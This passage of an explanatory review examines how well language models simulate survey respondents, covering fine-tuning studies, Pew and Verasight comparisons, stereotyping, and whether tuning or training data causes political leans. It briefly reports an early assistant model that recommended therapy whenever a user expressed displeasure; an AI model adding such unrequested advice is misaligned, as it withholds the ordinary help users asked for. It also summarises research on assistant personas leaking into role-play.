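On the GSS, further training helped more. Given the interviews and survey answers, Qwen matched 69.0 percent of participants' answers before training and 75.2 percent after, which was better than Claude Opus 5.5. The error in means fell to 0.11. But training didn't replace information about the person. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen with only demographics, accuracy was 62.2 percent and the error in means was 0.28, hardly better than Opus with the same profile and no further training.

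This task was easier than predicting answers to a new survey, because the model had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. An ensemble of decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6 percent by learning from the same kind of answers, without a language model.

Other researchers train models on the answers of whole groups, which polling organizations already publish. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, used 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people who didn't finish high school. The prompt names the group and asks the question. The researchers read the model's first-token probabilities for the lettered options and adjust the model to reduce this quantity:

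loss = Σ P(human) × ln[P(human) / P(model)], summed over the options.

The loss is zero when the two distributions match, and it rises steeply when the model gives too little probability to an answer that people choose. Suppose 20 percent of a group choose an option. If the model gives it a probability of 1 percent, that option adds 0.2 × ln 20 ≈ 0.60 to the loss. At 10 percent, it adds only 0.14. Training therefore pushes the model to match the variety of people's answers as well as the most common one. Training on only the most common answer worked much worse.

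Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys they had left out of training, and on 133 questions from the GSS. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the human answers and those of two versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta.

| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
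| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

Guessing equal shares for every answer gave a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the GSS. Before training, the base model did barely better than that, and the chat model did far worse because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Training almost erased the difference between the two models on the Pew questions, but not on the GSS. Both models were still well short of the best possible result, a distance of about 0.03, which the researchers got by resampling the human respondents.

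The gains carried over to groups that weren't in the training data. Santurkar and colleagues had found that early models matched people over 65 poorly. For this group, training reduced the base model's distance from 0.195 to 0.115.

Suh and colleagues didn't report signed bias, so we can't tell from their study whether the models leaned left, but their results for the two parties are suggestive. Before training, Llama 3 70B simulated Democrats more accurately than Republicans on the Pew questions, with distances of 0.118 and 0.174. After training, the distances were 0.079 and 0.093, so the gap between the parties had shrunk by three quarters.

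More data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that it would take 25 times as much data as they had to bring another small model, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to 0.07.

### New countries and new questions

Training is most useful if it works on questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the World Values Survey, using a similar method with countries in place of American groups. They trained models on 150 questions in 46 countries and kept some questions and countries for testing. The scores below measure similarity to the human answers in eight African countries that the models hadn't trained on, where 1 is a perfect match.

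| Llama 3 8B | Questions in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Base model, after | 0.858 | 0.773 |
| Assistant version, before | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| Assistant version, after | 0.881 | 0.783 |

Both versions learned a lot about how people in a new country answer familiar questions. On new questions, the base model hardly improved. The assistant version improved by 0.194, but it started so far behind that it ended only slightly above the untrained base model. Much of the training seems to have corrected the assistant version's overconfidence rather than teaching it what people in other countries think.

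In a control test, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a random one and scored the answers against the original country. On new questions in the African countries, the trained assistant version still scored 0.751, so most of its gain did not depend on the country named in the prompt. With or without training, the models' predictions also differed less between countries than people's answers did.

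The trained models did improve on a separate survey, Pew's survey of global attitudes. Even so, Cao and colleagues advise against using language models, specialized or not, to simulate survey results today. Like Suh and colleagues, they measured how far the models' answers were from the human answers, but not in which direction.

### Personas without individual records

Most researchers don't have hours of interviews with their respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, November 2026) presents a method that doesn't require any individual's answers. It starts from the problem that simulated people are too ideologically consistent. In three American surveys, their opinions on unrelated issues correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as real people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the three models tested, had this problem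 most severely.

A researcher can weaken these correlations by raising the temperature or telling the model that real people hold mixed views, but mostly because each persona then answers more erratically. Real people are mixed *and* fairly stable. Bang and colleagues therefore add fixed, randomly drawn traits to an ordinary demographic and political persona:

- how closely the person follows politics (25 percent closely, 35 percent somewhat, 40 percent rarely);
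- how important each of six values is to them, including tradition and security;
- where they depart from their own side, for example by being somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people who share their politics.

People who follow politics closely get no departures, and those who rarely follow it get many. This reflects a long-standing finding that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, while politically engaged people are more consistent. Bang and colleagues then make each persona's answers less random. Finally, they shift the answers to each question until the simulated totals match human totals, for the whole public or separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

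That last step uses the human totals to remove any lean in the averages, whatever the personas are like, so the method is not evidence that better personas would remove a lean. It does make the correlations between answers more realistic. On one survey, at 90 percent of human consistency, the error in these correlations was 1.65 for the new personas and 2.15 for the best alternative, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. When asked twice, the new personas switched sides on an issue 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for people over ten days and 15 to 18 percent for the alternatives.

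These figures are for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, once the totals for each party matched, telling the model that people hold mixed views gave a lower correlation error (1.91) than the new personas (2.22). GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure too uniformly to every question on an issue. The method also requires human totals for each question, so a researcher who can use it already knows the averages and learns only the pattern of opinions behind them.

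### Costs, commercial interests and a simpler alternative

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. After that, an answer from the combined simulation cost less than a cent at list prices, compared with about 12 cents for one from a participant in the second round. The interviews are worth the money only if researchers reuse the profiles many times, on questions the interviews help answer. Shorter interviews might be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript.

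All the interview evidence comes from one country and one language, and the participants were better educated than Americans in general. Only 2.3 percent hadn't finished high school, against a target of 10.6 percent. The benefit also varies between models. The combined profile removed 30 percent of the demographic simulation's error in means with GPT-4o and 50 percent with Claude Opus 5.5.

Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and a fourth holds equity in it. A fifth co-founded a similar company, Prior Foundry. The team designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They preregistered the main tests of accuracy but not the combined profile, the trained models or the measures of distortion,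 which include the error in means. They do report unfavorable results prominently, including the failure in the games.

They also compared the combined simulation with the public GSS of 2022, which was freely available before they began, to see how well each matched their participants' answers to 132 questions. The GSS averages were off by 0.15 standard deviations, against 0.16 for the simulation, and its distributions were closer to the participants' answers (a total variation distance of 0.071 against 0.106). The simulation was much better at predicting individuals, with 72 percent of answers right against 56 percent for the most common GSS answer. But for a question that a good survey has already asked, the old survey was the better guide to public opinion.

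## What the national survey comparisons of 2026 show

Park and colleagues' simulations showed almost no partisan lean, but they used one model and about a thousand people. Four comparisons from 2026 cover more questions, more models or, in one case, a real election. Their results differ on whether simulated participants exaggerate or understate the differences between groups, and the clearest overall lean among them was Republican.

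### Pew's digital twins

Many studies have compared simulated participants with the human respondents in Pew Research Center polls. Pew published its own test on 30 September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same study, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

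Larger errors for Republicans would be consistent with models defaulting to progressive answers, since Republicans' real views are usually further from those answers. But Black adults mostly vote Democratic, so a model that shifted everyone's answers to the left should simulate them fairly well, at least on questions that divide the parties. It might do badly on moral questions, because Black Americans are more religious than average.

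A stereotype of Black Americans as uniformly left-wing would also produce large errors. Morris found this pattern in the survey firm Verasight's first test, in 2025, where 85 percent of simulated Black adults disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 70 percent of real ones. Some of the measured error for Black adults may also come from the survey of real people, because estimates for smaller groups are less precise. This imprecision has little effect on the results for Republicans, who are a larger group.

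A large error in simulating Republicans can mean that a model makes them too liberal or that it makes them all hardliners. If the exaggerated differences in Pew's study also occur between the parties, simulated Republicans should often be too conservative, whereas a progressive lean would make them too liberal.

Pew has a stake in the question because its work depends on surveying people. Two days before the study appeared, Deane (2026) set out the organization's policy in *How Pew Research Center is, and is not using AI*: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

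### How groups can be too different and too uniform

Exaggerated differences between groups and nearly universal answers must appear on different questions. If 98 percent of a simulated sample agree with a statement, agreement in a group that makes up a third of the sample can't be lower than 94 percent, which leaves almost no room for a gap. A model can produce both faults by giving each persona the answer most likely for that kind of person.

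In this invented example, half the public are Republicans and half are Democrats.

| | Republicans who agree | Democrats who agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, people | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| First question, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Second question, people | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Second question, simulated | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The real gap between the parties is the same on both questions, but every simulated participant sides with their own party's majority. On the first question, most people in both parties agree, so the simulated gap disappears. On the second, the majorities fall on opposite sides, so the simulated gap is five times the real one.

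Researchers can measure this with eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

On the second question, party explains about 4 percent of the variation among people and all of it in the simulation. The total variance is almost the same, at 0.248 for people and 0.250 for the simulation, so a researcher who checked only the overall spread would see nothing wrong. The simulation raises overall agreement from 70 to 100 percent on the first question and lowers it from 55 to 50 percent on the second, although the model is not biased toward either side.

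Some prompts ask the model for the most likely answer, as Morris's 2025 prompt did by requesting the response "most likely given the question and persona". A model that follows this instruction perfectly will leave out every minority view that the persona doesn't predict.

### Simple predictors that do better

Chen and colleagues asked whether simulated participants are any better than a simple table of how similar people usually answer. Their July 2026 benchmark covers 10 questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They tested two Claude models from Anthropic and two Llama models from Meta. They gave each model a respondent's demographics and, for the American survey, the respondent's party and political views.

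For comparison, they built four predictors from half of the human respondents and tested them on the other half. The simplest always gave the most common answer to the question. A lookup table gave the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, or among a broader group if too few people matched. The other two were logistic regression and a random forest, standard statistical methods that learn how much each characteristic matters.

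On the American questions, the lookup table correctly predicted 58.9 percent of people's answers and logistic regression predicted 62.2 percent. The best language model only matched the lookup table, and the worst reached 49.6 percent. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8 percent of the time and the language models were right between 17.0 and 27.7 percent of the time. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion.

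This comparison favors the statistical methods in one respect, because they were trained on thousands of human answers to the same questions. No such answers exist for a question that nobody has asked. Still, the benchmark shows that researchers who already have a good survey gain little from using language models to predict individual respondents' answers from their demographics.

The models did much better at reproducing the answers of the whole population. Chen and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. On the American questions, the models' divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated a probability for every option, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. A simulation can therefore get the national totals nearly right while misrepresenting groups within the population.

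The misrepresentation was severe on some questions. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulations. Across the American questions and groups, the median increase in the share of variation explained (η²) was much smaller, at 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

Part of that typical increase could be an artifact of sample size. Chen and colleagues calculated the human η² from the full survey but the simulated one from only about 100 respondents per question. Groups differ more by chance in small samples, which raises η². With 100 respondents in seven political categories, purely random answers would give an η² of about 0.06. Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest group, so it may account for some of the two- to fourfold exaggeration they report, but it can't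 explain a rise from 10 to more than 60 percent.

η² can increase even when the gap between groups hasn't grown. Suppose party explains 4 percent of the variation in people's answers on a rating scale. If a model keeps the gap between the parties the same but halves the variance within each party, party will explain about 8 percent of the variation in its answers.

Asking for probabilities did not remove the exaggeration, so it does not come only from choosing the most likely answer. The median η² was lower with probabilities for some models and higher for others, which suggests that the models' picture of each group is itself too uniform. The stronger models were no better in this respect. With single answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger median increase than the small Llama 3.1 8B on both surveys. Bang and colleagues found a similar problem in a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which makes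 people's opinions too consistent.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with an even less demanding baseline, which assumes that groups don't differ and gives each one the survey's average answer. The models answered questions from ten American and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than the baseline.

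Compressing the gaps can't produce this result on its own. Suppose a group is 5 points above the national average. Using the national average as the estimate for that group gives an error of 5 points. A model that gets the national average right but shrinks the difference to 2 points has an error of only 3, while one that triples the difference to 15 points has an error of 10. A model can do worse than the national average only if it more than doubles the real difference, reverses it, or gets the national average wrong.

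Ratto found that the models erased differences between groups on some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This fits Pew's result for Black adults, but it is hard to reconcile with all models being biased in the same political direction.

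### Fourteen Senate races

Election results don't depend on what people tell a pollster. But most tests against them use past elections, whose results may be in a model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem because Morris and two co-authors fixed their forecasts five weeks before the vote.

They began with a table that divides Americans into 21 million cells by their characteristics. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. For each persona, they extracted the probability GPT-6-sol gave of that persona voting for each party. The test covered 14 competitive Senate races.

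The main measure is the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties. This is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large errors count more. The errors in the table are in percentage points and are based on preliminary returns from two days after the election. The third row can be calculated from the first two.

| | Silicon sample | Polling averages from the same day |
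|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average miss toward the Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Spread of the misses around that average | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The silicon sample was worse than the polls on every measure, though not by a wide margin. Nearly half of its squared error came from the shared bias toward the Republicans. A general progressive lean would produce the opposite bias, yet the same model had overstated Koreans' support for putting the environment ahead of economic growth.

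Much of the model's error also appeared in surveys of real people. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five organizations in six close Senate races, and every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrats' performance.

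National polls in the last three weeks of the campaign put the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote, but the party was on track to win by about 14. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) mainly suspects turnout. Morris thinks most good polls reached a politically representative sample but misjudged which of those people would vote.

The fairest estimate of the model's own contribution is therefore the difference between the two averages, about 1.9 points toward the Republicans. One plausible source is the matching of personas to the electorate that had just elected Trump in 2024, which may have kept the forecasts too close to that result. The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Verasight found the largest errors among the people whose votes are hardest to predict from the previous election and party loyalty: young voters, independents who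 leaned toward neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

The silicon sample also understated the differences between groups in the CNN Voter Poll, though it usually got their direction right (a correlation of 0.79). In Pew's study, by contrast, the differences were exaggerated. Part of the reason may be that Verasight used probabilities, which avoids the exaggeration caused by giving each persona's whole vote to the likelier party.

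Compression could also shrink the lead of whichever party is ahead, but the effect is small in a close race. Halving a 4-point lead changes the margin by only 2 points, so compression alone can't easily account for an average miss of 5.7 points.

The 14 races are also weaker evidence about direction than 14 independent races would be. They took place on the same day in the same national mood, so misjudging that mood would affect all of them. A Republican miss in one midterm doesn't show that GPT-6-sol would lean the same way in a year when the Republicans gained seats.

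Verasight sells surveys of its own panel of real people, so it benefits commercially when simulated surveys do badly. That conflict of interest matters less than usual in this test, because the election returns are public and Verasight didn't produce them.

### Verasight's earlier polls

In Verasight's first test, the simulated answers erred in the other direction. Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults in June 2025, and Morris had several OpenAI models answer as a persona of each respondent. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate, with an average error of 4 percentage points across the answers on Trump's performance. The worst model was off by 23 points, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 were also less accurate than GPT-4o mini. In the best simulation, 39 percent approved of Trump and 60 percent disapproved, compared with 42 and 55 percent of the people surveyed.

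Errors were again larger within some groups than in the overall figures. Disapproval was 8 points too high among young people and 15 points too high among Black adults. But it was 20 points too low among people whose race the survey recorded as "other", an error that a general anti-Trump lean would not have produced.

Morris also asked about a housing proposal too recent for GPT-4o mini to have learned much about in training. The proposal would limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that stop developers from building apartments and townhouses.

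| Answer | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation turned a minority position into a majority one. The error remains when people who didn't know are left out, since only 39 percent of those with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. Exaggerating the most common answer would have produced the opposite result. A pull toward the model's default answer might explain the error, but Morris didn't test this by asking the model without a persona. The error also isn't clearly progressive, because opinions on zoning don't divide neatly along party lines.

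The missing "don't know" answers are easier to explain. "Don't know" may be common in the population but rarely the most likely answer for a given persona, so a model that always chooses the most likely answer would omit it. The answer might also look unflattering, but a bias toward flattering answers isn't needed to explain the omission.

Verasight's first three studies had mostly discouraging results, and for the fourth, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the firm tried to build the strongest simulation it could. The study reports that simulated samples can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but still fail systematically on almost everything else and within groups. The firm concludes that simulated samples predict public opinion rather than measure it.

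Language models also neglect less common answers on topics other than politics. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* covers subjects such as how often people take a break from digital devices. On questions that allowed several answers, the model systematically left out some of the options that people chose.

Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, has reported better results. CMOtech UK describes a study in which the company's simulated answers fell within the range of several human samples on most questions. But voting intention differed by as much as 20 percentage points between human survey platforms, even though the researchers used the same design and quotas. A simulation could fall within such a wide range and still have a large error. The differences between platforms also mean that when a simulation is compared with a single human panel,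 such as Verasight's, some of the apparent error may come from the panel.

### How the accounts fare

Of the possible explanations, a progressive lean across all topics fits these results least well. Verasight's simulated respondents were slightly too hostile to Trump in 2025 but too Republican in 2026, and the 2025 errors within racial groups went in both directions. Models may still lean progressive on the environment and private morality, where earlier studies found the clearest progressive errors. Voting and presidential approval are poor tests of this, because knowing a persona's party helps a model predict a person's vote much more than their views on divorce.

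These comparisons barely test for social desirability bias. Neither party is seen as the respectable choice across the whole country, and the absence of "don't know" answers has a simpler explanation than social desirability.

Stereotyping has the strongest support. Pew, Ratto, and Chen and colleagues all found exaggerated differences between groups, in different surveys and with different models. But Ratto also found compressed differences on some topics, and Verasight found them in the midterms. Neither a general pull to the middle nor general exaggeration easily explains why gaps often widen but sometimes shrink. Choosing the likeliest answer for each persona can produce both effects, although it doesn't explain the zoning result.

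Machine bias predicts these changes of direction, but a different default answer on each topic would also produce them. Chen and colleagues' benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations because its prompts always described a person.

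## Whether the lean comes from alignment tuning or from training data

Researchers point to four possible reasons why a model pulls simulated participants toward its default answers. The people who rate answers during alignment tuning may reward agreeable and careful ones. Tuning may also give the model an assistant character that affects every other character it plays. The pretraining text may contain more writing from some groups than from others. Finally, the model may use knowledge that the simulated person would lack.

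| Cause | When the lean would appear | Where it would be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | During tuning | Questions where one answer sounds kinder or safer, whatever its politics |
| Assistant character | During tuning | Personas least like a helpful assistant |
| Training text | Already in the base model | Personas that leave out something important, such as party |
| Too much knowledge | Already in the base model, and more in better-informed models | Questions that are partly factual |

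### What tuning does to the variety of answers

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a base model with its tuned version. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this for three pairs of models, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. Each model answered in its own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the four answer options. This avoids models' tendency to prefer whichever option is labeled A. The models answered as members of the general public and as members of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

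The table shows the error in character (total variation distance) and the size of the differences between groups, where 1 means they are as large as the differences among people.

| Model pair | Error, base | Error, tuned | Group differences, base | Group differences, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

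The base models were much closer to the human answers, but by this measure they were hardly better than a guess that gave every answer an equal share, which would have scored 0.271. The base models did better at reproducing which groups differ most from which, with a rank correlation with the real pattern of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned models. Tuning generally helped only when the models estimated percentages.

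Simple mechanisms could explain why the base models understate differences between groups and the tuned models exaggerate them. If 30 percent of a base model's answers ignored the persona, every group difference would shrink to 70 percent of its real size. The tuned models could exaggerate differences by giving each group its most likely answer. Consistent with this, their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, measured by shared pairs of words, even at a temperature of 1.5.

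*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models on a much broader set of tasks. It combined 20 datasets, including political surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests, and tested how well 45 models could predict the answers of a described group of people. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than assuming that people chose each answer equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

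Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models to see how the effect of tuning varied with how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when all answers are equally common. Where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the models' prediction score by up to 40 points. The benefit fell steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, tuning made the predictions worse.

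Hu and colleagues also split the overall effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making the predicted answers less varied. They attribute the loss to a difference between the two kinds of training. Pre-training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model learns to cover the whole range. Tuning on ratings has no comparable penalty for leaving out a second acceptable answer, so the model can learn to give only one.

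Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from first-token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because each method suits its kind of model best. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from the better method rather than from tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' first-token probabilities are often close to an equal split. An equal split is nearly right when people are divided and badly wrong when they agree, so this alone could make tuning look helpful on consensus questions and harmful on divided ones.

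### From lost variety to a lean

Neither study shows that tuning causes a lean, because both measure distance, which has no sign. A model can lose variety without favoring any value. The training objectives that Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) set out in *Value Drifts* suggest a way to tell the two apart. If a question has two possible answers, careful and blunt, and training on ratings works perfectly, then

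tuned odds = base odds × (rater odds)^(1/β).

The base odds are how often the base model gives the careful answer relative to the blunt one, and the rater odds are the same ratio for how often raters prefer each answer. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

If raters are evenly split, the rater odds are 1 and the model's answers don't change. If 60 percent of raters prefer the careful answer and β is 0.2, the rater odds are 1.5, and 1.5 to the fifth power is about 7.6. If the base model gave the careful answer 30 percent of the time, the tuned model will then give it 76 percent of the time.

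When tuning turns a majority answer into a nearly unanimous one, the cause could be either a preference for that answer or a loss of variety. But a loss of variety alone can't turn a minority answer into a majority. If training simply squares the odds, for example, an answer with a 30 percent share falls to about 16 percent, whether it is careful or blunt.

A voting test from 2024 offers a rough example, though the models are now obsolete. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 tuned models choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. The researchers repeated the test with the base versions of three models.

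| Model | Votes for Biden, base | Votes for Biden, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 100 | 100 |

A loss of variety in the answers could explain Llama's change, especially since all 15 of the base model's votes for Trump came when his name was first. Mixtral went from a near tie to unanimity, which is better evidence that tuning added a preference. Qwen's base version already chose Biden every time, so its preference must have come from earlier training.

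The same base models also wrote more warmly about Biden's policies than about Trump's, and tuning widened the gap. The difference in positive-tone scores rose from 0.127 to 0.184 on neutral questions and from 0.012 to 0.117 on questions about the policies' harms. So in 2024 tuning seems to have strengthened a lean that was already partly there. But the models were not simulating voters when they produced these choices and descriptions, and Potter and colleagues did not identify which part of tuning was responsible.

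In SimBench, even the five best models were often worse than a baseline that gives every answer an equal share at predicting belief in conspiracy theories and agreement with Machiavellian statements, which recommend manipulating other people. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuning makes it harder for a model to simulate views that developers discourage. This fits a lean toward respectable answers, but the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, where no answer is disreputable. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9, far above its average, on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, a view that developers are unlikely to encourage. All five of the best models were tuned, so their poor predictions don't show that their base versions would have done better.

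### What the ratings reward

Human ratings could favor one answer because of who the raters are, what the developer tells them to prefer, or how the developer combines their judgments. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat human feedback as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Like a survey, it collects and combines people's judgments, but a good survey also defines the population it represents and doesn't tell respondents what to think. Developers often instruct raters on what counts as a good answer, and they filter out or merge raters' disagreements. If 60 percent of raters prefer the careful answer to each question and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the careful answer will be marked as preferred for every question in the training data.

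D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on OpenAI's public documents since 2017, not on an experiment, so it shows how a lean could enter but not that one did. Comparing models trained on different kinds of ratings could help test the argument. For *Community Alignment*, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States rated answers by their own opinions rather than by a rubric. If a model trained on such ratings leaned less than one trained under a rubric, the instructions to raters would be a likely cause.

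*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many models from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The developers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by using more requests for ordinary help. Such a model would make a poor survey participant, but its bias would be toward caution rather than toward the left.

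Bhatia and colleagues looked for the stage of tuning at which a model's positions change. They trained four small base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early in instruction tuning, before any training on preferences, and its direction depended on the examples. Llama 3 3B became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 (the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38). After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became more supportive instead, by 0.15. These shifts matched the examples. Across all topics, 72 percent of the relevant examples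 in WildChat were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Alpaca's support for nearly everything looks more like agreeableness than a political agenda.

Training on preferences then changed the models' positions much less. The preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in style, tone or length. In the formula above, the rater odds on the values themselves were therefore close to 1. This is evidence that ratings are not the main source of a lean, at least in models trained on these datasets.

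Climate change is an exception that Bhatia and colleagues don't mention in their summary. With one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, two of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27, while the third raised it by only 0.01. For abortion, the increases were between 0.05 and 0.11. Preference training could therefore strengthen a pro-environmental default even if it leaves most other positions unchanged. But the ratings in UltraFeedback come from a language model, so this result is weak evidence of what human raters reward.

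The effect of human ratings may depend on the training text. Developers usually train a reward model, itself built from a language model, to predict the raters' preferences, and this model scores most answers during tuning instead of a person. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in reward models' values to the pretrained models they were built from, with Llama and Gemma as the main examples. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data, so two companies could collect identical ratings and still reward different values.

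### The assistant behind the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, offers a theory behind the idea that an assistant plays every other character. In this theory, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting what people write next requires some representation of who is writing. Tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which has its own traits and preferences.

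The theory leaves open what happens when a user asks the assistant to answer as someone else. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one character plays another, either faithfully, by setting aside its own views, or unfaithfully, by letting them distort the performance. An assistant that faithfully plays a retired rancher should give a rancher's answers, as far as the model knows them. Only an unfaithful one would shift every role toward the assistant's own opinions.

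An experiment with coin tosses suggests that the assistant's preferences can spread to text that is not in its voice. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the model will calculate a probability with dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The preference also appeared across 50 variations of the tasks and sides of the coin. The base model gave both outcomes about equal probability.

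So tuning had created a bias outside the assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues call one explanation "persona leakage", meaning that the assistant's traits become more likely in all the text a model writes, but they note that other explanations also fit. Developers train models very hard to refuse to poison a city, so a mild opinion about gas boilers may not spread in the same way.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent their default assistant character. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, while answering 240 questions, and averaged the model's internal activity for each character. These averages varied most along a line from roles such as reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard and hermit, and the default assistant was almost at the reviewer end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant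 axis as the direction from the average of all the characters to the default assistant.

The models sometimes still answered as the assistant when they were given a role. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, was asked where it came from and named the company that developed it. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. This is direct evidence that the assistant can persist when a model plays a persona. But the researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant for this test, and a detailed description of a real voter may be easier to maintain than the single word "economist".

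Depending on the model, the default assistant's end of the axis was close to traits such as calm, methodical, conscientious, patient and generous, and far from petty, flippant and sarcastic. If these traits carry over into every persona, simulated participants should look kinder and more composed than real people, as GPT-4 did on the Big Five test. The theory gives less reason to expect a lean toward green taxes or the Democrats. Park and colleagues also found almost no partisan lean, even when the profiles contained only demographic and political facts, which would be hard to reconcile with a large political effect.

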